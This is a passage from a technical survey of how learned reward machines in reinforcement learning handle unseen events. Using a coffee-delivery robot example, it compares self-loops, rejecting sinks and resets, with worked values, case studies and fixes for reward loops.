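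If the new state has no outgoing edges, the default rule makes it a trap without any extra rules, because every event keeps the automaton there. In JIRP, by contrast, the solver freely chooses the value of any cell that no trace uses in a new state.

### Rare failures in Prob-IRM

Parac and colleagues start from a machine that only loops in its initial state, so it neither accepts nor rejects any trace. The learner adds edges as evidence arrives, but evidence for a prohibition is often scarce. They point out that a policy trained on a given machine mostly follows near-optimal paths. The agent may then record only goal traces along one route and miss the dead-end traces needed to learn a better machine.

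Learning from noisy traces makes it easier for the rules to miss a rare failure. ISA requires its rules to account for every trace, whereas Prob-IRM gives each example a penalty, and ILASP minimises the length of the rules plus the penalties of the examples they get wrong. If an edge for the plant adds more to this total than the penalty for the one trace that needs it, the learner leaves out the edge and treats the trace as a detector error. The weighting makes this less likely, because an example's penalty is inversely proportional to the number of examples of its kind, so a lone dead-end trace among many goal traces has a large penalty.

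Prob-IRM also generates examples from its existing machine to keep knowledge that no longer appears in the current data. It lists every path from the start to the accepting and rejecting states, takes every subsequence of each path, and labels each subsequence by the state the machine ends in. These examples can preserve a prohibition already in the machine, but they cannot add a missing one. The robot's four-rule machine has only one path, coffee and then the office. Its subsequences are (c, o), (c) and (o), and none contains the plant.

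The procedure can also turn the machine's default of staying in place into a training example. Suppose the machine has learned that touching the plant after coffee is a failure. One of its paths is now coffee and then the plant, and the plant alone is a subsequence of that path. The machine has no edge for the plant in u0, so it stays there, and Prob-IRM labels (p) as an incomplete trace. The next round of learning then receives an example in which touching the plant before coffee is not a failure, although no episode showed this. Parac and colleagues give each such example a quarter of the weight of a recorded one, so real episodes that ended at the plant could outweigh it.

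### Machines that call machines, and machines that refer to objects

*Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2023) keeps the default of staying in place but applies it to a whole hierarchy. In this extension, one reward machine can call another, as a program calls a subroutine. The hierarchy keeps track of the running machine, its state, and the calls that have not yet returned. If a label satisfies no applicable edge, all three stay unchanged.

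Tasks that reuse a reward machine inherit both its missing edges and its prohibitions. In one test domain, where the agent gathers materials and makes things from them, the tasks of making a book and making a map both use the machine for making paper. If the paper machine has no edge for a forbidden event, that event has no effect on either task while the paper machine is running. An edge in the calling machine does not help, because only the edges of the running machine apply. If the paper machine had an edge to a rejecting state for that event, the prohibition would apply in both tasks, since reaching a rejecting state anywhere in the hierarchy makes the whole task fail.

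*FORM* (Ardon, Parac and colleagues, 2025) uses first-order logic, which can refer to objects by their properties, so an edge can require "some blue checkpoint" or "all yellow checkpoints" without naming each one. If no formula holds, the machine stays in its state but stores the label in a buffer, which it empties when it next changes state. For example, the first yellow checkpoint does not change the state, but it counts toward "all yellow checkpoints" when the agent reaches the last one.

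The learner in *FORM* takes its vocabulary from the traces, so an edge cannot name an event that never occurred in them. Such an event can still satisfy an edge whose formula refers to a property. Ardon and colleagues learned a machine in a grid with two yellow checkpoints and reused it in grids with four and six. The same would work for a prohibition. If the robot had failed an episode by breaking a vase, and its detectors reported both the vase and the plant as fragile, an edge for "some fragile object" would cover the plant before the robot had touched one.

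However, someone has to provide the property, and the failure still has to occur. One task in *FORM* has a grid with five lava cells, and stepping on any of them ends the episode. Both the learner and the older method with ordinary events learned a rejecting state for lava, because both received dead-end traces from agents that had stepped in it.

### Repeated events in compressed traces

LRM uses staying in place for one kind of cell, where the label repeats the one just read. Toro Icarte and colleagues often compress their traces before the search by deleting consecutive repeats of the same label. In the cookie domain, this reduced a million recorded steps to about 49,000 labels on average. Compression lets the search find better machines in the same time, but the machine is then learned from traces without repeats, and the agent still reads the repeats when it later uses the machine.

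Without a safeguard, the optimiser can select a machine that fits the compressed traces but fails in use. The three rooms of the cookie domain open onto a hallway, where the agent spends many consecutive steps. Consider a machine that moves from u0 to u1 on the hallway label and back to u0 on the same label. On compressed traces, where each visit to the hallway is a single label, its state records whether the number of visits is odd or even, which may help to predict the next label. In use, the machine switches state at every step in the hallway. A visit that starts in u0 should end in u1, but it does so only if it lasts an odd number of steps, so a visit of 7 steps ends correctly and a visit of 4 or 8 steps ends in u0.

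Toro Icarte and colleagues therefore add a constraint whenever they compress:

if δu(u′, σ) = u, then δu(u, σ) = u, for all machine states u and u′ and every label σ in the traces.

If a label brings the machine into a state, the same label must keep it there. In the integer program, this constraint is d(u, σ, u′) ≤ d(u′, σ, u′). The switching machine violates the constraint because the hallway label both enters and leaves u1.

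For the robot, the constraint fills one empty cell correctly. Coffee brings the machine into u1, so a second coffee keeps it there. The constraint also rules out the machine that rewards two office visits without coffee, because in that machine the office leads into u1 and then out of it. That machine fits the traces once compression has shortened (o, o) to (o).

The constraint applies only to labels that occur in the traces, and only in states that the label itself leads to, so it does not cover mail or the plant, which are not in the robot's data. It also assumes that a repeated label carries no information. If a task required the agent to press a button two steps in a row, compression would remove the second press from the traces and the constraint would stop the machine from counting it.

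### Angelic and demonic completion

Model-based testing compares a program's behaviour with a state machine that specifies it. The specification often omits some inputs in some states, and testers have names for two ways of filling these gaps. Angelic completion applies the same rule as staying in place. It adds a loop for each missing input, so a correct program is expected to ignore that input. Demonic completion sends each missing input to a new state, often called chaos, in which any later behaviour is acceptable.

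The machine never leaves a chaos state, just as it never leaves a rejecting sink. But chaos allows the program to do anything after a missing input, so no test can fail from then on. If (u1, p) led to a rejecting sink, the machine would predict 0 for every step after the plant, and a single reward of 1 at the office would contradict it. If it led to chaos instead, a reward of either 0 or 1 would be acceptable. An ordinary reward machine cannot contain a chaos state, because it must output one particular reward at every step.

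## Moving to a rejecting sink

Staying in place treats an unseen event as irrelevant, whereas a rejecting sink treats it as a permanent failure. Adding such a sink to a partial automaton does not change which strings it accepts, but adding one to a learned reward machine amounts to a prediction that unseen events make the task fail. JIRP's faster learner, RPNI-RM, sends every missing transition to a rejecting sink.

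### Why the rule is harmless in a textbook

The completion that Straubing and Weil describe takes a few lines of code in the Algorithms Library Toolkit, a collection of automata programs from the Czech Technical University in Prague. In the robot's machine, leaving "done" aside, the code would add a fail state and nine transitions, one for each of the five empty cells and four that keep the machine in the fail state.

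The toolkit's documentation describes the result as equivalent to the original, which is correct for an automaton that only accepts or rejects. It can also be correct for a reward machine whose task is already completely specified. In *Lecture 2*, a set of course slides on reward machines, Alechina and Logan start from a formula in LTLf, a logic for statements about finite sequences, and note that its reward machine corresponds closely to an automaton that accepts the sequences on which the formula is true. A missing transition in that automaton means that no continuation can make the formula true, so adding a rejecting sink loses nothing.

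A learned machine has no formula behind it. A construction in Xu and colleagues' convergence proof helps show why this matters. They translate a reward machine into an automaton that reads pairs of label and reward and accepts a sequence exactly when the machine would give those rewards. Pairs the machine never produces lead to one extra sink state. From u0, for example, (office, 0) leads back to u0 and (office, 1) leads to the sink.

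The same construction, applied to the robot's partial machine, sends both (mail, 0) and (mail, 1) to the sink because the machine defines no reward for mail in u0. The automaton then rejects every sequence in which mail comes before coffee, whatever the reward, as if the event were impossible. But the robot can walk into the mail room, and the reward machine must then output a number. The textbook rule does not supply one, so anyone who completes a reward machine with a sink must also choose the sink's reward.

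### How RPNI-RM reaches its empty cells

RPNI-RM adapts RPNI (regular positive and negative inference), an older algorithm for learning automata from accepted and rejected sequences. Like other state-merging algorithms, it starts from a prefix tree, here with the recorded rewards on the transitions, and tries merging pairs of states. One merge may force others, because each state in a deterministic machine can have only one next state per label. If the result contradicts a recorded reward, RPNI-RM undoes the merge and tries the next pair. Its running time is polynomial in the number of symbols in the sample.

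The order of merges affects the outcome. von Berg and Aichernig describe a common scheme, the red-blue framework. Red nodes are states the algorithm has settled on as distinct, starting with the root, and blue nodes are their direct successors. The algorithm tries to merge blue nodes only with red ones, and a blue node that fits no red node becomes red. RPNI accepts the first merge that works.

On the robot's traces, this goes as follows:

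1. The algorithm compares the node for c with the root. The office gives 1 after coffee and 0 at the root, so the merge fails and c becomes a state of its own, u1.
2. It compares the node for o with the root. Merging them forces (o, o) into the root, (o, c) into u1, and the two nodes for a delivered coffee into each other. All the rewards agree, so the merge stands.
3. The node for a delivered coffee remains. It has no outgoing transitions, so it could merge with anything. The episode ends there, which makes the choice irrelevant, and the example keeps "done" as a separate state.

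The merges already let the machine generalise to (o, o, o, c, o), a sequence that no trace contains. It predicts a reward there because it treats every office visit without coffee alike. The same five cells are still empty, and RPNI-RM sends them to a sink whose output Xu and colleagues call "fixed but arbitrary".

JIRP's convergence guarantee does not cover RPNI-RM, because it accepts the first workable merge and can therefore miss the smallest machine. Xu and colleagues report that in practice its policies usually still converge to optimal ones.

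### The robot takes the clear route

Suppose the sink gives reward 0. Mail before coffee, mail after coffee and a second coffee all count as failures, although none of them affects the true task. The two plant cells are right, because the robot can't earn any reward after touching the plant. So the sink gets two of the five cells right, compared with three for staying in place.

| Route from the coffee machine | Value with a sink | Value when staying in place | Value in the true task |
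|---|---|---|---|
| Through the plant | 0 | 0.729 | 0 |
| Through the mail room | 0 | 0.590 | 0.590 |
| Clear | 0.478 | 0.478 | 0.478 |

The robot takes the clear route and earns 0.478, 19% less than the 0.590 it could have earned. Under the stay-in-place machine, though, it would have earned nothing. The robot also avoids the plant without any dead-end trace, which the rule-learning methods would have needed.

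A rejecting sink makes the machine cautious. If the machine is right in every cell the traces have crossed and the true rewards are never negative, then on any sequence of events it gives the true rewards up to the first unseen event and 0 from there on. A policy's value under the machine can therefore be lower than its true value but never higher. Staying in place gives no such bound. For example, the plant route has a value of 0.729 under a machine that stays in place, but its true value is 0.

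The bound doesn't measure how much the robot loses. If every path to the office ran through the plant or the mail room, the best value under the machine would be 0, and a robot that never moved would be as good as any other.

Accidents can also keep the robot from finishing a task it could still complete. If someone bumps the robot into the mail room while it is carrying coffee, it is three steps from the office, and its position is worth 0.81 in the true task. In the sink, however, every action has a value of 0, so the learned values no longer favor going to the office. The same happens if the robot crosses the mail room on its way to the coffee machine.

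A robot that moves unreliably will also keep away from harmless places. On the office grid that Xu and colleagues use, the robot slips into each of the two adjacent squares with probability 0.05. If the clear route ran beside the mail room for five steps, the robot would stay out of the sink with probability 0.95^5 ≈ 0.774. A detour of two more steps would avoid that risk and multiply the value by 0.81, so the robot would prefer the detour. It would walk ten steps to avoid the mail room, although it could safely have walked through it in six.

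### What the sink pays

Any output value for the sink fits the traces, but the choice affects the policy because the agent compares the return from staying in the sink with the return from finishing the task.

Under the sink convention, the robot can fail soonest at the coffee machine. It can step off and back on, and the second coffee event sends the reward machine to the sink. If the sink gives a reward r at every step and the episode is long, this is worth 0.9 · (r + 0.9r + 0.81r + …) = 9r when the robot first leaves the coffee machine. The clear route is worth 0.478, so failing is better for any r above about 0.053. With r = 0.1, failing is worth 0.9 and the robot would never deliver anything.

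A reward of zero in the sink is safe here only because ordinary steps also give zero. Many designers give a small negative reward for each step so that the agent hurries. Suppose each ordinary step gives −0.2, the delivery step gives 1, the sink gives 0, and there is no discount. The clear route has seven ordinary steps before the delivery, for a total of 1 − 1.4 = −0.4. Stepping off the coffee machine gives −0.2, and stepping back on leads to the sink, for a higher total of −0.2.

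| Cost of an ordinary step | Deliver by the clear route | Enter the sink after two steps | Better choice under the machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.1 | deliver |
| 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.2 | fail |

The two options are equal at a penalty of 1/6. Above that, the robot fails on purpose because failing ends the penalties with the smallest total loss.

In this example, a correct machine would let the robot use the mail route, which totals 0 when the penalty is 0.2 and so beats the −0.2 for giving up. The sink blocks that route and also lets the robot give up without a penalty. The earlier lower bound no longer holds either, because a reward of 0 is higher than the true task's reward for an ordinary step.

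A designer can fix this by making the penalty for staying in the sink at least as large as the penalty for carrying on. If the sink also gives a reward of −0.2 per step, a robot that fails loses 0.2 for every step left in the episode, which is worse than −0.4 when more than two steps remain. If the sink ends the episode, the whole penalty has to come on entry, and here it would have to exceed 0.2.

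### A success state used as a sink

A user of the public reward_machines code reported a more direct form of the problem after applying value iteration, a method that computes the best action in every state, to one of the office grid machines. The machine's task was to collect coffee and mail and bring them to the office. It was written by hand rather than learned, but the code still needed a default for events that no edge covered.

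By default, an event without an edge sent the machine to its terminal state, the same one that a successful delivery led to. The code attached rewards to pairs of machine states rather than to events, and moving from "has coffee and mail" to the terminal state gave a reward of 1. An event without an edge in "has coffee and mail" therefore also gave 1.

The agent collected the coffee on step 12 and the mail on step 20. It then walked to a plant three steps away and received its reward of 1 on step 23. The office was nine steps from the mail. With a discount factor of 0.9, the plant was worth 0.81 from the mail and the office 0.43, so the plant was the better choice under the machine's rewards.

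The user added a second terminal state for uncovered events. Entering it also ended the episode, but gave no reward. With this change, the agent went past the plant and reached the office on step 29 for a reward of 1. The report covers a single machine, and its author only suspected that others had the same fault, but the listed trajectories show each step and machine state.

This default would work worse for the robot's machine. Every uncovered event after coffee would lead to "done" and give 1, so the robot could step off the coffee machine, step back on and finish, for a value of 0.9. The textbook rule avoids this by sending missing transitions to a new state. A programmer who reuses an existing terminal state instead has to check what reward the machine gives for entering it.

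### JIRP's case studies

Xu and colleagues tested JIRP on three problems, inferring the machines with a version of RPNI from the software library libalf. In one problem, the simulated car must drive from A to B, stop for exactly one time unit at each intersection when on an ordinary road, and not stop at all on a priority road. It receives a reward of 1 if it arrives having obeyed these rules.

The second problem is the office grid, which has four tasks. The simplest is to bring coffee to the office, and the longest require visits in an order such as office, coffee, office again, then mail. The third problem, the Minecraft world, is a 21-by-21 grid where the agent gathers materials and uses them at the right places. To make a bridge, for instance, it must collect wood, then iron, then wood again, then use a factory.

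They compared JIRP with two methods that have no reward machine. One is ordinary Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience. Bits added to its state record which labels have occurred. The other is hierarchical reinforcement learning, where one controller picks a label to reach next and neural networks choose the movements. The results are averaged over ten runs and the four tasks in the two grid worlds.

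| Problem | Episode length | JIRP reaches the optimum within | Both baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 100 steps | 100,000 steps | near zero for up to 2,000,000 steps |
| Office world | 1,000 steps | 150,000 steps | 60% of the optimum within 200,000 steps |
| Minecraft world | 400 steps | 400,000 steps | 50% of the optimum within 600,000 steps |

(The paper's introduction gives 60% for the Minecraft baselines too.)

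The added bits help only when it is enough to know that something has happened. In the office task that requires two office visits with coffee in between, the bits are the same before and after the second visit. In the car task, a bit that records a stop at some earlier intersection does not show whether the car has stopped at this one. A reward machine can record both the second office visit and the stop at the current intersection.

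These results support learning a machine but provide little evidence about the sink, because the baselines have no cells to complete and Xu and colleagues ran JIRP with only one completion rule. An experiment could test the sink by completing the same partial machine once with loops and once with a sink, then training a policy on each.

A rejecting sink suits the car task because violations are permanent, so an unseen move that happens to be illegal should lead there. The task's true machine has four states: driving on a priority road, driving on an ordinary road, having stopped, and a sink for having broken a rule. Even so, Xu and colleagues' diagram of the true machine omits some transitions, which they explain are self-loops with reward 0. An omitted transition in the diagram therefore means "no effect", whereas the learner treats a missing transition as failure.

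The inferred machine matched this one only on attainable sequences, so the two could differ on others. The car task has three propositions, which give eight labels. With four machine states, that makes 32 state-label pairs, not all of which the environment can reach.

The sink suits the grid tasks less well. Their descriptions list events that must occur in order and forbid none, so an event that plays no part in the task should usually leave the machine in its current state. RPNI-RM sends it to the sink unless a trace in the sample contradicts this. JIRP still found optimal policies, probably because episodes were long, the agent kept taking some random actions, and it still received the true reward. If the agent crossed a harmless square and was then rewarded for finishing, the episode contradicted the sink and entered the sample. But a policy that avoids the sink produces fewer such episodes.

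JIRP collected counterexamples in batches and inferred a new machine at most once every 30 episodes in the grid worlds and once every 100 in the car task. At the episode lengths in the table, that allows at most 5 new machines before convergence in the office world, 10 in the car task and 33 in the Minecraft world.

Each correction can also discard some training. When JIRP replaces a machine, it copies the learned action values from an old state to a new one only if the two give the same rewards on every label sequence, including sequences that use filled cells. Suppose the robot learns that mail after coffee changes nothing. The new u1 gives a reward of 1 on (m, o), where the old u1 gave 0, and the new and old u0 also differ on (c, m, o). The robot therefore starts with fresh values in both states, although its old values for the clear route were correct.

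### Systems that do get stuck

In some systems, nothing useful can happen after an invalid input. For example, a network protocol may close the connection after an illegal handshake message and return an error for every later message. Kruger, Junges and Rot (2026), in *Error-awareness Accelerates Active Automata Learning*, study how to learn models of such systems. They call a system error-persistent if only errors can follow an error, and give fatal errors, shutdowns and exhausted resources as further examples.

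They study active learning, where the learner chooses inputs, sends them to the system and observes the outputs. To build a model, their algorithm adds a sink state and sends every transition that produced an error or is undefined there. But the basic version builds a model only after trying every input in every state it has identified, so its sink represents observed errors, not missing data.

A learner that knows errors persist can stop each test at the first error, because later inputs would reveal nothing new. In a toy version of TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, Kruger and colleagues start with seven test sequences containing 18 inputs. Cutting each sequence off at the first expected error leaves 11 inputs. If the learner also has a complete and correct description of which sequences avoid errors, it needs only one test with two inputs. In their experiments, strong prior knowledge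 of this kind sped up learning by orders of magnitude, and limited knowledge sped it up by about one order of magnitude.

This approach relies on an error-persistent task and an error signal. The robot's task is only partly error-persistent, since touching the plant is a permanent failure and visiting the mail room is not, and the designer would have to know which events belong to which group. The robot also gets no error signal. Touching the plant gives a reward of 0, as does an ordinary step, so a learner cannot detect the failure from the reward alone until the robot reaches the office and receives nothing. If the building's detectors reported "task failed" as an event, a learner could send only those transitions to a sink and leave the mail transitions unchanged.

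### The choice in general automata tools

Libraries for learning automata usually let the user decide how to handle unseen events. Von Berg and Aichernig write that libalf, the library used in JIRP's experiments, no longer seems to be in active development, so someone repeating the work would probably use a different one. In their own library, AALpy, the user can supply a function that changes the model after the last merge, for example by adding loops or a sink.

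AALpy also has a helper function, make_input_complete, which adds a transition wherever a state lacks one for some input. In *Common interface for all automaton types*, a discussion post about the library's design, zwergziege complains that this step alone takes 24 lines of case distinctions because each type of automaton stores its transitions differently. In a Moore machine, the output belongs to the state, so a new transition needs only a destination. A simple reward machine is a Mealy machine, where the output belongs to the transition, so the function must also assign a reward to each transition it adds.

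Libraries differ on whether completion changes a machine. A comparison method in *Class Automata*, from the Java automata-learning library LearnLib, searches for a sequence on which two automata differ, and counts a transition that is undefined in only one of them as a difference. The robot's partial machine and its completion with a sink are therefore different under this test, while the Algorithms Library Toolkit would treat them as equivalent. LearnLib's test is more useful for a reward machine because it distinguishes "no data" from "failure".

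In FlexFringe, another state-merging tool, "sink" has a different meaning. Verwer and Hammerschmidt (2025), in *FlexFringe*, trace the idea to a learning competition whose data included rejected sequences, where the tool needed a "garbage state" for everything that only rejected sequences reached. That state was much like a rejecting state learned from dead-end traces. In the probabilistic automata that FlexFringe now learns, a sink is by default a state that the training data reach fewer than a chosen number of times. The algorithm does not consider sinks for merging, and it omits them and the transitions into them from the finished model unless the user asks to keep them. The user can also have them merged with ordinary states or with one another at the end.

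A FlexFringe model can lack a transition that a few traces took. If a designer completed the model with a rejecting sink, events that occurred in the data, and were perhaps harmless, would count as failures. For a reward machine, this could remove a rare but valid way of finishing the task.

The same FlexFringe model can be strict or lenient about missing transitions. With Laplace smoothing, it can add a small count to every event, so that an unseen event is unlikely instead of impossible. Verwer and Hammerschmidt take the strict approach when they look for faults in software logs. They flag a sequence as abnormal only if it needs a transition that the model lacks or stops in a state where no training sequence stopped.

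Their test data come from the logs of a distributed file system. The model learns from 4,855 normal sequences, then classifies 553,366 other normal ones and 16,838 abnormal ones. Under the strict rule, a normal sequence with a new order of events sets off a false alarm, for the same reason that the robot's machine treats the mail room as a failure. Verwer and Hammerschmidt found that smaller models detected faults better but were harder to interpret. Smaller models probably detect faults better because they have merged more states. Each merge pools the transitions of the states it joins, so a normal sequence is less likely to reach a missing transition.

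## Returning to the start or to an earlier state

A rejecting sink turns every unseen event into a permanent failure. A milder rule cancels the agent's progress but lets it try again. In the robot's machine, an unseen event in u1 would lead back to u0, so the robot could fetch another coffee.

### Three operations called a reset

People use the word "reset" for at least three operations:

- In a machine reset, the reward machine returns to u0 while the environment carries on. The robot stays where it is but loses credit for its coffee. This is the reset convention.
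- In a fallback, the machine returns to the most advanced state that the latest events still support, which may lie beyond u0.
- In an episode restart, the environment and the machine both return to their starting states.

Some learners need to restart episodes. Rens and Raskin (2020), in *Learning Non-Markovian Reward Models in MDPs*, use L*, an algorithm that learns a machine by trying event sequences from the start and recording the outputs. In their example, an agent finds a treasure map, then needs equipment or a guide, and may find neither. They therefore assume that someone can reset the environment, the agent and the machine to the start, while the agent keeps what it has learned. They concede that this is not always feasible.

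An unseen event can also restart the episode. In *rm_environment.py*, part of the public reward_machines code, an episode ends when the reward machine reaches a terminal state, and the next one starts with both the environment and the machine in their initial states. The default described earlier sent unseen events to a terminal state, so it ended the episode. Apart from any reward on entry, this has the same value to the agent as a sink that always gives 0, but it saves training time because the agent doesn't have to go through the remaining steps.

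### Falling back to the longest match

The fallback rule comes from the Knuth-Morris-Pratt algorithm, which finds a short string in a long text without rereading any of the text. After a mismatch, it works out how much of what it has just read could still be the beginning of a match.

For the task "a, then b, then c", the machine's state can be the number of events matched so far, from 0 to 3. Each new event extends the matched sequence, and the next state is the length of the longest ending of the extended sequence that is also a beginning of a, b, c. If the machine has matched a, b and reads another a, the longest such ending of a, b, a is the final a, so the next state is 1. If it reads another b instead, no ending of a, b, b begins the task, so the next state is 0.

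On the stream a, b, a, b, c, the conventions give these states:

| Rule for unseen events | a | b | a | b | c | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | yes |
| Reset | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | no |
| Stay in place | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | yes |
| Rejecting sink | 1 | 2 | failed | failed | failed | no |

The reset misses the match because the event that breaks the first attempt also begins the second. Staying in place gives the reward by ignoring the second a and b. On the stream a, b, x, c, where x is an unrelated event, staying in place gives the reward and fallback does not. Fallback is therefore right for a task whose events must directly follow one another, such as entering a door code, and wrong for an errand, where unrelated events can happen between steps.

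If all the events in the task are different, fallback leads only to state 0 or 1. If events repeat, the machine can keep more of its progress. One of the office-grid tasks is to visit the office, the coffee machine, the office again and then the mail room. If the agent returns to the coffee machine after the first three visits, its last two visits match the first two steps of the task, so the machine falls back to state 2.

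A learned machine can have loops and branches, so counting matched events isn't enough. A designer could instead drop the oldest events one at a time until the remaining ones lead from u0 through filled cells only. In the robot's machine, (c, c) leads through an empty cell but (c) does not, so a second coffee leaves the machine in u1. Mail and the plant lead to u0. Fallback and reset differ only in the cell (u1, c).

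### Machines that go back

Some hand-built machines return to earlier states, but on events whose effects the designer knows. In the cookie domain, Toro Icarte and colleagues draw a machine that moves to u2 or u3 once the agent knows which room holds the cookie. Eating the cookie returns the machine to u0, the state in which there is no cookie. Pressing the button again also takes the machine out of u2 or u3, because the old cookie disappears and a new one appears in a random room. In the treasure task of Rens and Raskin, the agent can sell its treasure, equip itself again and repeat the hunt without finding a second map.

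A learner can acquire such an edge from traces. Suppose a bump could make the robot spill its coffee, and the detectors reported the spill as s. If the trace (c, s, o) ends without reward and (c, s, c, o) ends with a reward of 1, the robot loses credit for its coffee when it spills and regains it by getting a new one. A machine with two non-terminal states must then have a transition from u1 to u0 on s.

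None of the learners examined returns to the initial state u0 by rule when an event is missing from the data. JIRP's solver may choose u0, as in run C, but only by chance. Abate, Almulla and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Task Automata for Reinforcement Learning Using Hidden Markov Models*, learn an automaton that stays in its current state on such labels. They also test whether each label that does occur can be treated as having no effect, by merging the states it connects and checking whether the smaller automaton still classifies every recorded sequence correctly. This removes edges that exist only because the agent could not reach one place without crossing another.

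Reward machines written by language models don't provide an example of a reset on unseen events either. *ARM-FM* (2025), a method in which a language model writes the reward machine, uses a template with a catch-all line that sends any other event in u0 back to u0. Since u0 is the start state, that line is consistent with both staying in place and resetting. A designer could choose to reset on unseen events, but there is no recorded use of this in these systems.

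### A reset as an action

*Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (Kazemi, Perez and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest precedent, although it builds the machine from a logical specification instead of learning it. The agent acts in one unending episode and maximises its average reward per step. Learning algorithms for this setting typically require that the agent can get from any state to any other, and a machine that enters a branch it cannot leave can make this impossible. The method therefore adds an action that returns the machine to its start while the environment carries on. The agent chooses when to use this action and receives a negative reward c for it.

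They also use what they call hard resets. Their automata may guess, and a wrong guess can lead to a state from which success is impossible. A hard reset sends the machine from such a state back to the start, again with a penalty of c, so the agent wastes less time there. This does not change which policies are optimal.

The construction works for absolute liveness specifications, tasks in which a successful sequence stays successful when any finite sequence is added before it. Kazemi and colleagues prove that a deterministic automaton that reads infinite sequences describes such a task exactly when every continuation that succeeds from the start state also succeeds from every other reachable state. The start is then the least favourable reachable state, so returning there by mistake wastes time but never makes the machine accept a sequence that fails the task.

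Without the plant, the robot's errand has this property, since getting coffee and then reaching the office succeeds whatever happened before. Adding the plant removes the property, because the robot can't succeed after touching it. Even then, a machine in u0 still gives a reward for coffee followed by the office.

### What the robot does after mail

The reset convention gets only one of the five empty cells right, mail before coffee. Fallback also gets the second coffee right.

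When the robot chooses its own route, it behaves as it would with a sink. It would lose the coffee by walking through the mail room, so it takes the clear route and earns 0.478. If a bump sends it into the mail room with its coffee, it can earn no more reward with a sink. After a reset, it can still complete its errand by walking three steps back to the coffee machine and eight steps along the clear route. This is worth 0.9^10 ≈ 0.349, well below the 0.81 for walking straight on to the office.

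The chance to recover also makes the robot less cautious. In the earlier example of a clear route beside the mail room, the sink made the robot prefer a detour (value 0.387) to the direct route (0.370). If a robot that slips needs three steps to get back to the coffee machine, the reset raises the value of the direct route to between 0.41 and 0.42, so the robot takes the direct route instead.

Resetting to u0 doesn't protect the robot before it gets coffee, because the machine is already in u0 and an unseen event changes nothing, just as if the machine stayed in place. If the shortest way to the coffee machine runs through the plant, the robot takes it and can then earn no reward, whereas a sink state would have kept it away from the plant.

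Repeated events cause another error. In the office grid of Toro Icarte and colleagues, an event occurs whenever the agent is at the corresponding location. If the robot bumps into a wall at the coffee machine and stays there for a second step, the coffee event occurs again and resets the reward machine from u1 to u0. Each further repeat switches the state again, so the robot may leave for the office with coffee while the reward machine is in u0. The fallback rule prevents this error, as does the constraint that LRM adds when it compresses traces.

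### A cycle worth more than delivery

Resets become dangerous when the machine also rewards intermediate steps, as hand-built machines often do. In the treasure task, finding the map gives a reward of 10, hiring a guide 25, reaching the treasure 90 and selling it 35.

Suppose the robot's designer adds a reward of 0.3 for coffee in u0, expecting the robot to receive that reward once per episode. Suppose also that the machine has learned from earlier failures to reject the plant, and that a second coffee leaves it in u1, as under fallback. The mail room is then the only place that resets the machine.

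A robot that has just collected its coffee can now walk three steps to the mail room, which returns the machine to u0, and three steps back, which earns another 0.3. If it does this forever, the value from the coffee machine is

0.3·γ^5 + 0.3·γ^11 + 0.3·γ^17 + … = 0.3·γ^5 / (1 − γ^6).

| Discount factor γ | Deliver by the clear route (γ^7) | Repeat the cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.478 | 0.378 |
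| 0.95 | 0.698 | 0.876 |
| 0.99 | 0.932 | 4.88 |

With γ = 0.9 the robot delivers the coffee, and with γ = 0.99 it never does. The change comes at about γ = 0.932. (Below about 0.56 the robot also prefers the cycle, because 0.3 after six steps is then worth more than 1 after eight, but designers seldom discount so heavily.)

The cycle requires an intermediate reward that the machine gives again after a reset, a reachable event that causes the reset, and a discount factor high enough that many small rewards are worth more than one large one. With γ = 0.99, any reward above about 0.057 per coffee is enough. In an episode of 1,000 steps without discounting, the robot could complete 166 laps and collect 49.8, compared with 1 for a delivery.

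Under the plain reset convention, the robot doesn't need the mail room. It can step off the coffee machine and back on, which resets the reward machine, then step off and on again to earn 0.3. This four-step cycle is worth 0.3·γ^3 / (1 − γ^4), or 0.636 with γ = 0.9, so even the less patient robot stops delivering. Staying in place or using a sink doesn't create these cycles, because neither leads from u1 back to u0.

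If the true task gives the 0.3 only once, a learner that still receives the true reward would detect the error on the first lap, when the trace (c, m, c) produces rewards 0.3, 0, 0 but the machine predicts 0.3 for the last step. In JIRP, this counterexample rules out u0 as the next state of (u1, m). But the wrapper in *rm_environment.py* ignores the environment's rewards and passes on only the machine's, so an agent trained through it would not get this correction. The review prompt in *ARM-FM* has the language model look for "unintentional loops" in a machine before training, which is a sensible time to catch this one.

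### Paying once or charging for the reset

The designer can add a state, u0′, to record that the machine has already given the reward for coffee. It is a copy of the start state u0, except that coffee leads to u1 with reward 0. Every reset from u1 goes to u0′ instead of u0. Repeating the cycle then earns no more reward, and a robot that accidentally enters the mail room can still fetch another coffee and deliver it.

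Alternatively, the reset can subtract the reward the machine gave earlier. If mail in u1 gives −0.3, the agent loses 0.3 on step 3 of each lap and regains it on step 6. With discounting, the later gain is worth less than the earlier loss, so endless laps are worth about −0.14 with γ = 0.9 and −0.15 with γ = 0.99. Without discounting, they are worth 0. Delivery is better in every case.

A more exact version of the penalty assigns each machine state a number, its potential. At every step, the agent receives γ times the potential of the state the machine enters, minus the potential of the state it leaves. These extra rewards, known as potential-based reward shaping, do not change which policies are optimal. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of 1/3 for u1 and 0 for the others, getting coffee adds 0.3, each further step with coffee subtracts about 0.033, and a reset subtracts about 0.333. From the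 coffee machine, the extra rewards add up to −1/3 for both the cycle and a delivery, so only the original rewards determine which is better. Toro Icarte and colleagues generate shaping rewards automatically from a given machine.

The reset penalty that Kazemi and colleagues use does not depend on what the agent earned before the reset, and it has to be large. Let c be the negative reward for a reset, and let p be the long-run share of steps on which the agent resets. Every other step gives at most 1, so the average reward is at most p·c + (1 − p). Let p_min be a lower bound on p among policies that keep resetting. If c is below −1/p_min, then p·c is below −1 for these policies and their average reward is negative, whereas an agent that stops resetting averages at least 0. If the least frequent of these policies reset once every 20 steps, the penalty would have to exceed 20.

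The proof covers policies that choose actions based only on the current environment state and machine state. An agent with unlimited memory could reset after one step of good behaviour, then after two, then after three. Its resets become so rare that its average reward matches that of an agent that never resets, but it still violates the specification.

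## How policy training spreads the effect of a filled cell

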